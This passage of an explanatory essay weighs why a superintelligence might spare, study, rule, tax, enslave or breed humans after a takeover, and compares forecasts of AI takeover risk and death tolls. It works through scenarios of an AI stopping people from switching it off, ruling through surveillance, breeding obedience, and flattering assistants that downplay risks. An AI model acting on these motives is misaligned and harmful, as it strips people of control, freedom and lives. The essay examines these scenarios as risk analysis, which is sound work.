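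He thinks obedience would at least be easier to correct. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began cutting people up. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey him.

### Is anything more interesting than people?

The replacement argument also applies to an AI that values people for being interesting, because it could replace us with anything it found more interesting. Musk is probably right that we are more interesting than Mars, but a superintelligence could take Mars apart and build something else. Alexander asks whether we are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people. We might be at first, but after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI would probably find the lizard-people more interesting.

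The AI might also be interested in features of people that we don't much care about. Alexander imagines a case where the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, while their cooking follows from a few simple facts about taste. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody nutrient sludge.

*AI Needs Us?*, a forum post, makes the best case that nothing else could take our place. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of the letter A have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A random string of a million letters has about the highest complexity possible because the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string. According to the post, a human life may be so complex that no description much shorter than the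 life itself would capture it. If so, an AI that wanted to know what people would do next would have to keep them and watch.

The post adds an argument from chaos, using billiard balls. Small errors grow with every collision. If each collision made an error ten times larger (an invented figure), an error of a billionth of a degree would become

10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 degree

after nine collisions. In the calculation that the post cites, predicting the ninth collision means allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. By the 56th, the calculation has to include every particle in the universe. Human society is presumably at least as hard to predict as a game of billiards.

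One reader of *AI Needs Us?* objected that nobody can know more digits of pi without computing them, so by the same reasoning the AI would turn us into computers to calculate pi. The post's author replied that people are more complex than pi. That is true by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program can print any number of digits of pi. But by the same measure, random noise is more complex than people. The billiard table example has a similar problem, because people throw out billiard tables even though they are unpredictable.

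Another reader thought people would always lose such a contest, because nobody designed us to be interesting. This is convincing if the AI wants the most interesting thing possible, but people might still qualify if it is satisfied with anything interesting.

### What interest has done for flies and chimpanzees

An AI could meet Musk's condition that it find people more interesting than rocks and still mistreat them. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies are usually harmed. A curious AI might keep half of humanity happy and make the other half miserable as a control group, or it might keep people in tanks and prod them. Scientists have occasionally made colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. Shin mentions a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer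 has destroyed humanity except for five people, whom it tortures for entertainment or revenge.

Studying people also doesn't require a living society. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations. Most of the simulated people would be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. The superintelligence would then study other kinds of mind, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

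*AI Needs Us?* replies with a problem from Iain M. Banks's novels. A simulation good enough to predict people might have to contain beings who hope and suffer as people do, so switching it off would amount to killing them. That would trouble an AI with a conscience, but such an AI wouldn't need to find us interesting to spare us. Another reader accepted that the AI would need some real people to check its simulations against. It might keep them on thousands of planets with false skies, where they would live without knowing that anyone was watching. But the AI wouldn't necessarily need eight billion people for this, and might not need any once the simulations were accurate.

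Chimpanzees are a better test than flies because people find them fascinating, and they have lived under human power for a long time. They are among our closest living relatives, use tools, and have a social life that people can recognise. Jane Goodall began watching them in 1960 in what is now Gombe National Park, Tanzania, and researchers have followed the same community ever since. Yet farmers cleared most of the forest around the park. They had nothing against chimpanzees, but they needed land to feed their families, and scientists' interest in the animals didn't change that.

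Other scientists kept chimpanzees in cages because they found them interesting. In the 1970s, researchers in New York raised a young chimpanzee named Nim in human homes and taught him signs to find out whether an ape could learn language. He had affectionate carers and a great deal of attention. Once the researchers had their data, they sent him back to a primate centre in Oklahoma, which later sold him to a medical laboratory. Animal-welfare campaigners got him out, and he spent the rest of his life at a sanctuary in Texas. The scientific interest in him lasted about four years, but other people, most of whom had no research to do on him, remained fond of him until he died.

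American laboratories also bred chimpanzees in the 1980s for research on AIDS, but infected animals rarely became ill, which made them much less useful and left a surplus. The government agency that funded most of the work stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015 and began sending its animals to sanctuaries. People kept these chimpanzees alive partly out of a sense of obligation to them.

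Interest can lead to care, at least in humans. Musk could point out that chimpanzees still exist, and that Gombe is a national park largely because Goodall's work made people care about what lived there. But humans already had the capacity to care about animals, and an AI might not have the capacity to care about people. An AI might also be able to make something more interesting than people, while humans could not make a more interesting chimpanzee.

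### How machines can be curious

A simple form of curiosity is already common in machine learning. An agent in a maze may get no reward until it finds the exit, so at first it has almost nothing to learn from. Its designers can add a second reward for encountering something unexpected. The agent predicts what it will see next, and this reward is larger when the prediction is worse. This gives it a reason to try corridors it hasn't seen.

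Surprise can be measured in bits. If the agent gave an event a probability of p, the surprise when it happens is

−log₂ p

A fair coin toss gives 1 bit. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 gives

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

A letter of ordinary English carries much less surprise than a random letter, because the letters before it usually narrow the choice. After "elephan", almost every reader expects a "t". Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about 1 bit per letter for a reader who knows the language well. A page of 2,000 random letters therefore contains about 9,400 bits of surprise, and a page of good prose of the same length about 2,000, so an AI that wanted only surprise would prefer the random page.

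Experiments show that this happens to real agents. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent kept earning rewards from the television because it could never predict the next picture, and it took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. A superintelligence with the same reward would not need people, because radio static would be more surprising than any conversation. Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something very dull to us would score higher than anything we would call interesting.

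The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a definition that avoids the problem. As Isaksen and colleagues explain it, a system that tries to learn as fast as possible will look for things it has only partly mastered. It is rewarded for getting better at prediction, so it gains nothing from material it already knows or from noise, which it can't learn to predict.

| What the AI reads | Surprise per letter at first | After long study | Total reward for improvement |
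|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 4.7 bits | 4.7 bits | 0 |
| English, as a beginner | 4.7 bits | About 1 bit | About 3.7 bits |
| English, as an expert | About 1 bit | About 1 bit | 0 |
| A page it knows by heart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This kind of curiosity is much closer to ours, but it has an awkward consequence for Musk. If the average error starts at e₀ and falls to e₁, e₂ and so on until it reaches a final level eₙ, the rewards add up to

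(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₀ − eₙ

All the terms in the middle cancel, so however long the AI studies a fixed subject, its total reward can't be more than the difference between its first error and its last. Its interest in any subject that doesn't change must therefore run out, and the faster it learns, the sooner this happens.

Human unpredictability would not keep people interesting to an AI that values getting better at prediction. The AI could not improve at predicting any behaviour that is unpredictable even in principle, so it would find that behaviour as dull as static. It would eventually learn to predict the rest. The argument in *AI Needs Us?* is strongest for an AI that seeks surprise, but random noise would suit that AI even better than people would.

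People do change, however. They write new music and invent new sports, and a curious AI could keep learning from them as long as they produced patterns it hadn't seen. But to stay interested, it would have to learn more from people than from anything else it could study. An AI that always studied whatever it learned from fastest might lose interest in us once other AIs produced art and mathematics more quickly than we did.

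Schmidhuber himself has said that curious AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in our civilisation until they fully understood them. After that, he expects them to be interested mainly in one another, much as people are mostly interested in other people. He finds this fairly reassuring, since AIs that had moved to richer parts of the solar system might not bother us. But that depends on their having no use for the Earth, and curiosity would no longer give them a reason to protect it.

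### A small taste for real people

The weakest part of Musk's argument is the word "maximally". An AI that wanted the world to be as interesting as possible would have to compare us with everything else it could make from our atoms, and it would probably find something more interesting. An AI with many other aims and a modest interest in people could keep us without making that comparison.

People would survive on this basis only if the AI's taste met three conditions. First, it would have to want real people, as a collector may refuse a perfect copy of a Roman coin because no Roman ever spent it. Otherwise, it might accept simulations or other creatures instead. Second, its liking for us would have to last after it had learned everything about us. Third, it would have to want us alive, because otherwise a frozen specimen would be enough.

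An AI's interest in people, or amusement at them, wouldn't need to be strong to protect them, because a secure AI would give up so little by sparing them. It would fail to protect people in the same conditions as slight care for them would.

Training might give an AI an interest in people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who find other people fascinating, including novels and gossip, and some of that fascination might become a preference of the model's own. We can't rule this out, but it is a weak thing to rely on, because nobody has shown that any present model has a lasting interest in real people that would survive a great increase in its power.

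An AI that found people interesting or amusing might also not want many of them. A coin collector wants one or two good examples of each kind. If an AI kept 5,000 people, which might be enough for a lasting population, that would be only about one in 1.6 million of those now alive. The number of horses in Soares's example also fell, though by much less.

How the AI treated the people it kept would depend on what it considered a genuine person. If it wanted them as they naturally are, it might leave them alone on a large nature reserve, where they would live better than pets. But an AI that was strict about authenticity might also refuse to cure their diseases or stop their wars, since people have always had both.

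## Why might an AI oppress people instead of killing them?

An AI that kept people because it found them interesting would probably still stop them from leaving or building a rival AI, and an AI with no interest in them might rule them for other reasons. Ruling people takes more work than ignoring them, because it requires watching them and enforcing rules for as long as they live. An AI would do this only if people could get in its way or if it wanted something that living people could supply.

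### When control costs less than killing

The river AI needs to stop people from switching it off, but it doesn't have to kill them to do that. In the extreme case Clark describes, people formally keep the right to override the AI but can never use it. He finds the same situation in old fiction. The machine in a story by E. M. Forster keeps people alive and supplied until they can't do without it. Isaac Asimov's Machines quietly limit human interference because they calculate that people will be better off that way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has discussed deliberately building something similar, an "AI Nanny" with surveillance and policing powers to keep humanity safe from itself.

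An AI has this motive only if people can still obstruct it and guarding them would cost less than killing them. Killing is a single expense, while guarding goes on for ever. Let g be the yearly cost of guarding people, k the cost of killing them, and δ the value the AI puts on something next year compared with the same thing now. It does better by guarding when

g/(1 − δ) < k

Suppose that guarding people takes 1 unit of resources a year and killing them takes 50 units once (both figures are invented). If the AI's yearly discount factor, δ, is 0.9, guarding takes a discounted total of 10 units, so the AI guards them. If δ is 0.99, guarding takes 100 units, and killing takes fewer resources. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to kill people, unless its goal includes their welfare or it gets something from them.

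The motive doesn't depend on anyone's labour, so it could last after machines had taken over all the work. Until then, an AI that needed engineers and farmers would have an extra reason not to kill them, and it could rule through existing governments, as conquerors have often done. After that, better weapons and surveillance would make people easier to kill and to guard. Shulman thinks guards for everyone would use little energy. If killing and guarding people both took almost no resources, even a slight preference about whether they lived would determine whether the AI killed them.

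### Taxing people like a king

A ruler can also take what people produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He first assumes a government strong enough to punish the AI for theft, then considers scenarios in which people's position is progressively worse.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | If the restraint works | If it fails |
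|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | A punishment that costs people less than the theft would | It buys the zinc | It steals the zinc |
| Several AIs rule, and people can move | Losing producers to a rival | It takes part of the zinc | It takes everything, and people flee |
| One AI rules everybody | Losing future production | It taxes people | It takes everything, and people produce less afterwards |
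| The AI has one chance to take anything | People produce only enough for themselves | It pays in advance | It ignores them |

The third case is the closest to what people usually mean by an AI takeover. Thompson borrows its logic from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off it. If the AI takes everything, it gets a large amount S this year, but people then have little reason to work, so it gets only a small amount s in each later year. If it taxes them, it gets a moderate amount T every year. It never pays for zinc, because taxing gets it zinc for nothing. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything when

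T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose the AI can either take everything, which yields 100 tonnes now and 10 a year afterwards, or tax people, which yields 30 tonnes every year. It will tax if δ, the value it places on a tonne next year relative to a tonne now, is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 tonnes and taking everything is worth 190.

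Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since backups could keep it going indefinitely. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate, or to a fair hearing before confiscating anything, because people produce more when they trust their ruler. He concludes that people would lose everything only if they couldn't punish the AI, they couldn't escape to a rival, and the AI cared little about the future. He therefore warns against training AIs to have short-term goals. Other researchers recommend such goals because they make an AI less likely to seek power, but Thompson thinks a short-sighted AI would be a worse ruler if it did get power.

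The same reasoning applies to slavery. An AI that owned people would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them as far as this increased their output. Thompson calls the AI's self-interest a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but an owner's self-interest protects a worker only if the worker is expensive to replace. On the sugar plantations of the eighteenth-century Caribbean, many owners worked enslaved people to death because buying new captives from the slave ships was cheaper than keeping the people they already had healthy.

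Thompson's AI can't replace people. He assumes that they keep a comparative advantage in making zinc, since the AI's processing power might be better used on projects such as interstellar engineering. But as with the woman who baked loaves, the AI might gain more by giving people's land to machines. Suppose the AI in the example takes the 100 tonnes, spends the equivalent of 200 on machines, and then gets 60 tonnes a year from the land where people lived. At a δ of 0.9, the plan is worth

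100 − 200 + (0.9 × 60)/0.1 = 440

tonnes, compared with 300 from taxing. An AI with a δ of 0.5 wouldn't buy the machines, because the plan would lose it 40 tonnes. Once machines can replace people, the patience that protects them in Thompson's model becomes a reason to get rid of them.

His last case comes from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for delivery. It will do this if β is at least I/E. Here β is how much it values a later delivery relative to an immediate one, I is what it gains by ignoring people, and E is what the zinc is worth to it after payment. If I is 40 and E is 50, β has to be at least 0.8.

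The bandits' victims could make this work if they all held back, but eight billion people would find that harder. The AI in this case can also only steal, trade or walk away, whereas a slave owner can also force workers who refuse to produce a surplus.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to pollute less. But it is unclear what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing they have.

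### Applause and hostages

An AI that wants approval may rule people to get it. If it wants them to *say* they approve, it can use threats, much as a dictator gets long applause by watching who stops clapping first. If it wants them to *feel* approval, threats won't be enough, so it might use drugs, constant propaganda or surgery. This second kind of oppression would be harder to recognise because nobody under it would complain.

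Wanting approval would give an AI a reason to keep people alive only if simulated admirers wouldn't satisfy it. It would be a reason to oppress them only if the AI also didn't care how it got their approval. An AI that wanted people to approve freely, after hearing the arguments against it, would have to leave them able to disapprove.

An AI that wanted human approval wouldn't care whether people could do useful work. Its motive could last as long as its values did, and it might treat people worse as it learned more about the brain. The approval motive is therefore more worrying than extraction if it arises, though it is less likely to arise because it needs an unusual goal.

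An AI might also hold people hostage if someone else cared about them and had something the AI wanted. During a takeover, that could be a government that still controlled nuclear weapons or chip factories. Later, it could be a rival AI with some concern for people. The AI would keep its hostages if the ransom it expected, allowing for the chance of not getting it, was worth more to it than the resources needed to hold them.

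If one AI cares about people, another might keep them alive as hostages and hurt them to extract larger concessions from it. The first AI would remove this motive if it reliably refused to make concessions, though it might have to let some hostages die before anyone believed it would refuse.

Human labour doesn't matter here either. An AI that had defeated every government and rival would lose this motive, because nobody with any power would be left to bargain for people. It might still keep a few people in case it met someone who wanted them, such as the aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, though those aliens accepted a file instead of living people.

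### Is a kind master still a master?

All these AIs use people for something, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even an AI that kept us in comfort for our own sake would enslave us. He uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without regard to the other's interests or opinions, even if he never does. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, in which the doors are open and there is also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less as he likes.

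Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over us would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for our benefit, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can resist it. Citizens can argue with a democratic government, vote against it and ultimately overthrow it, but a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

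Changing the rules wouldn't solve this. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate even though most voters don't understand its decisions. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that when the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, there is no institution to reform. A legal right to overrule the AI would be useless if nobody could enforce it or tell when to use it.

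To satisfy Sparrow, an AI would have to be *unable* to act against our interests, not just certain never to want to harm us. Presumably its design would have to make it impossible for it ever to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build this into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because people could never correct a mistake in its idea of what was good for them.

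Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, such as Ian Carter, think it matters how likely the interference is. Any ten of your neighbours could lock you in a cellar if they agreed to, but you aren't their slave, because they almost certainly won't. Republicans, who think being at someone's mercy is enough to make you unfree, can answer that the police would come looking for you, whereas nobody would come looking for humanity if a superintelligence imprisoned it. But that doesn't show that being at the mercy of someone who will never hurt you is as bad as being hurt.

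*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several futures that the physicist Max Tegmark imagined in his book *Life 3.0*. In one, an all-powerful AI acts as a zookeeper, keeping some people who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. In another, the AI is a protector god. It makes people as happy as it can, but intervenes only in ways that let them feel in control of their lives, and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. In a third, the AI is a benevolent dictator. Everyone knows it is in charge, and most people welcome its strict rules.

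All three AIs dominate people to much the same degree by Sparrow's definition, but anyone choosing a future for their grandchildren would still care which AI was in control. That is the best argument for giving welfare more weight than freedom from domination. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted online, goes further, arguing that refusing to hand over control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that letting them make important decisions might one day look like letting a ten-year-old make them.

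But ten-year-olds grow up, and they usually have more than one adult they can complain to. Sparrow also argues that dependence reduces welfare because it is itself unpleasant. Pettit suggests testing whether people are free by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People ruled by an AI would have reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. It is also hard to make plans while worrying about how a superior will react.

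This is a strong objection to the zookeeper and perhaps to the dictator. It doesn't apply to the protector god, because people who don't know they have a master have no reason to flatter him. They would pass Pettit's test, but the test is reliable only if people have an accurate sense of who has power over them. If they have lost anything, the loss doesn't change how their lives feel.

If oppression means coercion that harms people, the zookeeper oppresses them, while the protector god does so only if losing control is itself a harm. Sparrow concedes that people might have to accept life as an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he sees this as a threat, not a promise. He thinks the danger is a reason to consider stopping research that could lead to superintelligence.

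### What breeders did to dogs

Welfare is also an unreliable standard when the keeper can change the creatures it keeps. Dogs descend from wolves, but most dogs are happy to live with us, while a wolf in the same flat would be miserable. Breeders chose the dogs that suited people, so dogs' contentment partly results from human preferences.

The changes can be quick. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from a fur farm, choosing only the tamest in each generation. Within a few generations, some cubs wagged their tails and whined for human attention. They liked captivity, which their ancestors had only put up with.

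A standard formula in animal breeding gives a rough idea of what a keeper could do to people:

change per generation = h² × selection differential

Suppose an AI lets only the more obedient half of humanity have children. If obedience follows a bell curve, those parents are about 0.8 standard deviations above average, a gap called the selection differential. Assume that h², the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on through their genes, is 0.4 for obedience. The next generation is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 standard deviations more obedient. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the shift is 3.2 standard deviations, provided that the selection doesn't use up the genetic variation. The average person would then be more obedient than 99.9 per cent of people today. An AI that could edit genes or brains could make the same change sooner.

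Most of the motives for keeping people could also lead an AI to breed them for traits it wanted. Obedient people are easier to guard and tax. An AI that wanted approval could breed people who sincerely approved of it. Even an AI that was fond of people might breed them in harmful ways. Pug breeders were fond of their dogs, but still gave them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

After enough generations, people might sincerely say they were content even if the AI had not treated humanity well, so asking them would tell us little. Few people who hope an AI will look after their descendants imagine it breeding them to be happy and docile, as people have bred pugs. A defender of welfare could still say that such people are better than no people, or than unhappy ones.

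### Losing control without a ruler

People could also lose control of their future without any AI wanting to rule them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, ideas need people to spread them, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, the people in them lose their influence. The losses reinforce one another, since a state that gets its tax revenue from AI companies has less reason to pass laws that protect its citizens' incomes.

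Ordinary competition could lead to oppression even if nobody wants people out of the way, because firms that wait for human approval grow more slowly. Suppose that firms which leave every decision to AI make up 1 per cent of the economy and grow by 10 per cent a year, while firms that consult people grow by 3 per cent. The first group would overtake the second in about 70 years. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, it would do so in about 20.

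The process could begin while people still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AIs. If these teams beat people working alone but produce work that doesn't reflect human values, more of the economy will drift away from those values. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the same process formally, with a person's reliance on an AI adviser changing over time. An adviser that can only talk may still gain influence if following its advice makes people more likely to follow it again.

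*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth, because they own the capital and would receive the profits. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. People would also remain the main customers for culture, which would limit how hostile it could become to them. Most people own little capital, so this would concentrate power, but in a small group of humans rather than in AIs. The post questions how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a small group taking control or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

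The objection is convincing for well-aligned AI, but the post also describes how things might go wrong with slightly misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. In this scenario, companies sell assistants that flatter their users and play down distant risks, because that is what customers prefer. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. But millions of AIs would meanwhile be working on alignment, and they might fix the problem before it had gone far.

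Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory leaves out politics. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and they treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. He still thinks people who live off the AI industry could end up in serious conflict with people who have lost their jobs to it.

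Resistance may well slow the process, but it works best while people are still needed. The studios settled with the writers because they couldn't make films without them. The Luddites had less leverage, and Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-run security apparatus to contain a revolution, so strikes and riots might both stop working.

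Gradual disempowerment should at least give people more warning than a sudden takeover would, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they could wait to see the problem more clearly and then use AI to help solve it. But waiting is safe only until disempowerment becomes permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, so people would have to stay able to run things like a power grid or a court without AI. They could lose these skills without noticing, because nobody would find out that the old staff had forgotten how to run the grid until someone asked them to.

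## How do assumptions about motive change forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters often give the risk from AI as a single percentage, which doesn't show what they think an AI would want. Two people may both say 10 per cent even though one thinks a takeover is unlikely but would kill almost everyone, and the other thinks a takeover is likely but most people would survive it.

The table multiplies the chance of a takeover by the share of people who would die in one, to give the average person's risk.

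| Chance of a takeover | If 25% of people would die | If 50% would die | If 95% would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.95% |

Someone convinced by Pinker or LeCun would put the risk in the bottom row or lower. If AI systems don't want power, few of them will take it, so what a victorious AI would do with people hardly affects the risk. Christiano and Soares disagree mostly about the columns, which reflect what an AI would do with people after it had taken power. With these figures, moving up a row multiplies the risk by 20, while moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by almost 4.

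### One motive can affect both factors

An AI that cares strongly about people is less likely to take over, because it counts the harm to them as a reason not to. Slight concern is too weak to prevent a takeover and affects only how many people die afterwards. Impatience makes a takeover less attractive to an AI, but it also means the AI would give up more by sparing people.

It is therefore a mistake to estimate the two factors separately and multiply them. Suppose half of all powerful AIs would care about people and half wouldn't. The caring ones have a 4 per cent chance of taking over and would kill 10 per cent of people, and the uncaring ones have a 36 per cent chance and would kill 90 per cent. The average chance of a takeover is 20 per cent and the average death rate is 50 per cent, which suggests a risk of 10 per cent. The real risk is

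(0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.36 × 0.9) = 0.164

or about 16 per cent, because nine out of ten takeovers are by uncaring AIs.

The same problem gets worse with more factors. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog splits the case for AI doom into five stages, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a low number. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* calls this the multi-stage fallacy, and points out that even a 90 per cent chance of failure at every stage gives a total of only 59 per cent. Multiplying is sound if each estimate assumes that the earlier stages have already gone wrong. But that is hard to do, because an AI that had got past its developers' training and monitoring would probably be more dangerous than the one we first imagined.

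### Greenblatt's calculation

In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research on deaths from an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt estimates only the second factor. He considers three causes of death.

The first is industry. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because of war, impatience or neglect, at around 20 per cent. That gives

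0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of these problems, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. Some AIs might also not want rapid growth. He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

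He gives much less weight to AIs that actively want people dead.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Active hostility | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The last row applies only if industry doesn't cause extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the total is

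0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone now alive.

He doesn't show how he got the 35 per cent, but it fits his other figures. When industry doesn't kill everyone, it still kills about 16 per cent of people on average. Leaving out extinction, the takeover kills about 21 per cent of the rest. Together they kill

1 − (0.84 × 0.79) ≈ 0.34

and hostility adds a little more.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and nobody has data to check them against. They are mainly useful for showing which guess matters most. One reader accepted the structure but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader gave about 1 per cent to care that came from training, reasoning that developers who managed to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader gave another 1 per cent to bargains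 with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent to AIs keeping people because aliens might want them.

If c is the chance of a slight motive, and the motive fails 15 per cent of the time, the chance that industry kills a large share of people is

1 − 0.85c

If c is Greenblatt's 85 per cent, the result is 28 per cent, before his small allowance for AIs that don't want rapid growth. If c is 12 per cent, in the middle of the reader's range, the result is 90 per cent. The failure rate matters much less. Raising it from 15 to 40 per cent, with c still at 85 per cent, raises the result only to 49 per cent.

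The largest disagreement about deaths after an AI takeover is over whether the AI would have any motive to spare people. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that he could see the chance of the AI caring slightly about people getting down to 50 per cent, but not to 10. Soares thinks slight care is almost as hard to produce as full alignment, so he would put the chance close to zero.

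### Halfway or all the way

The published forecasts don't all measure the same thing, but they are close enough to compare. Levin is another reader who replied to Greenblatt.

| Forecaster | Chance of a takeover | Deaths if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Not part of his estimate | About half of people on average |
| Christiano | 22% | About a 50% chance that most people die |
| Levin | About 37%, if his figures are read as below | About 89% of people on average |
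| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence | Almost everyone |

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people die because of one at 11 per cent. Together these imply a 50 per cent chance that most people die if AI takes over, which is the figure in the table. He warned that his figures had about half a significant digit, and that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent another.

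Other people's estimates have changed too. A comment in the same discussion as Christiano's reply to Soares, apparently by Greenblatt, first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI in power would kill more than 99 per cent of people. A later edit lowered this to about 20 per cent. These figures rest on very little evidence, since no AI takeover had occurred in the meantime to inform the change.

Levin thinks deaths on the scale of a third or a half of humanity are unlikely. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, 8 per cent that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and 29 per cent that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in something like a zoo. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about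 half the passengers survive.

He also expects people who see what is coming to fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. For industry to kill billions as a by-product instead, the AI would first have to disarm people without killing them. It would have to care enough about them to choose a gentle method, but not enough to avoid boiling the oceans afterwards. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and then deaths rise steeply.

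This is a good argument that an intermediate death toll is less likely than AI killing everyone or no one. But it doesn't rule out Greenblatt's average, since an AI with an even chance of killing everyone or no one would also kill half of people on average. The comparison with plane crashes is weaker if an AI can choose how many people to save. For example, an AI that cared slightly about people might keep a million alive in shelters and kill everyone else.

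Levin's 89 per cent also depends on what he counts as a takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure comes out if every deadly case is a takeover and half of people die in the middle group:

(29 + 4)/37 ≈ 0.89

None of the 63 per cent would then be takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were instead takeovers in which AIs killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 33/47, or about 70 per cent.

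Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about both factors. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by Bentham's Bulldog, reports that they find the outcome about as obvious as a human losing at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But Soares is much less sure what would happen to the last few humans than he is that we would lose the universe. In the discussion with Christiano, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

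### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

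The first estimate is about 167 times the second. Disagreement about whether AI would spare people can't explain much of that gap. Even if the worried group expected a takeover to kill everyone and the sceptics expected it to kill only a quarter of people, that would explain a factor of four and leave a factor of about 40. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about whether the catastrophe would begin at all.

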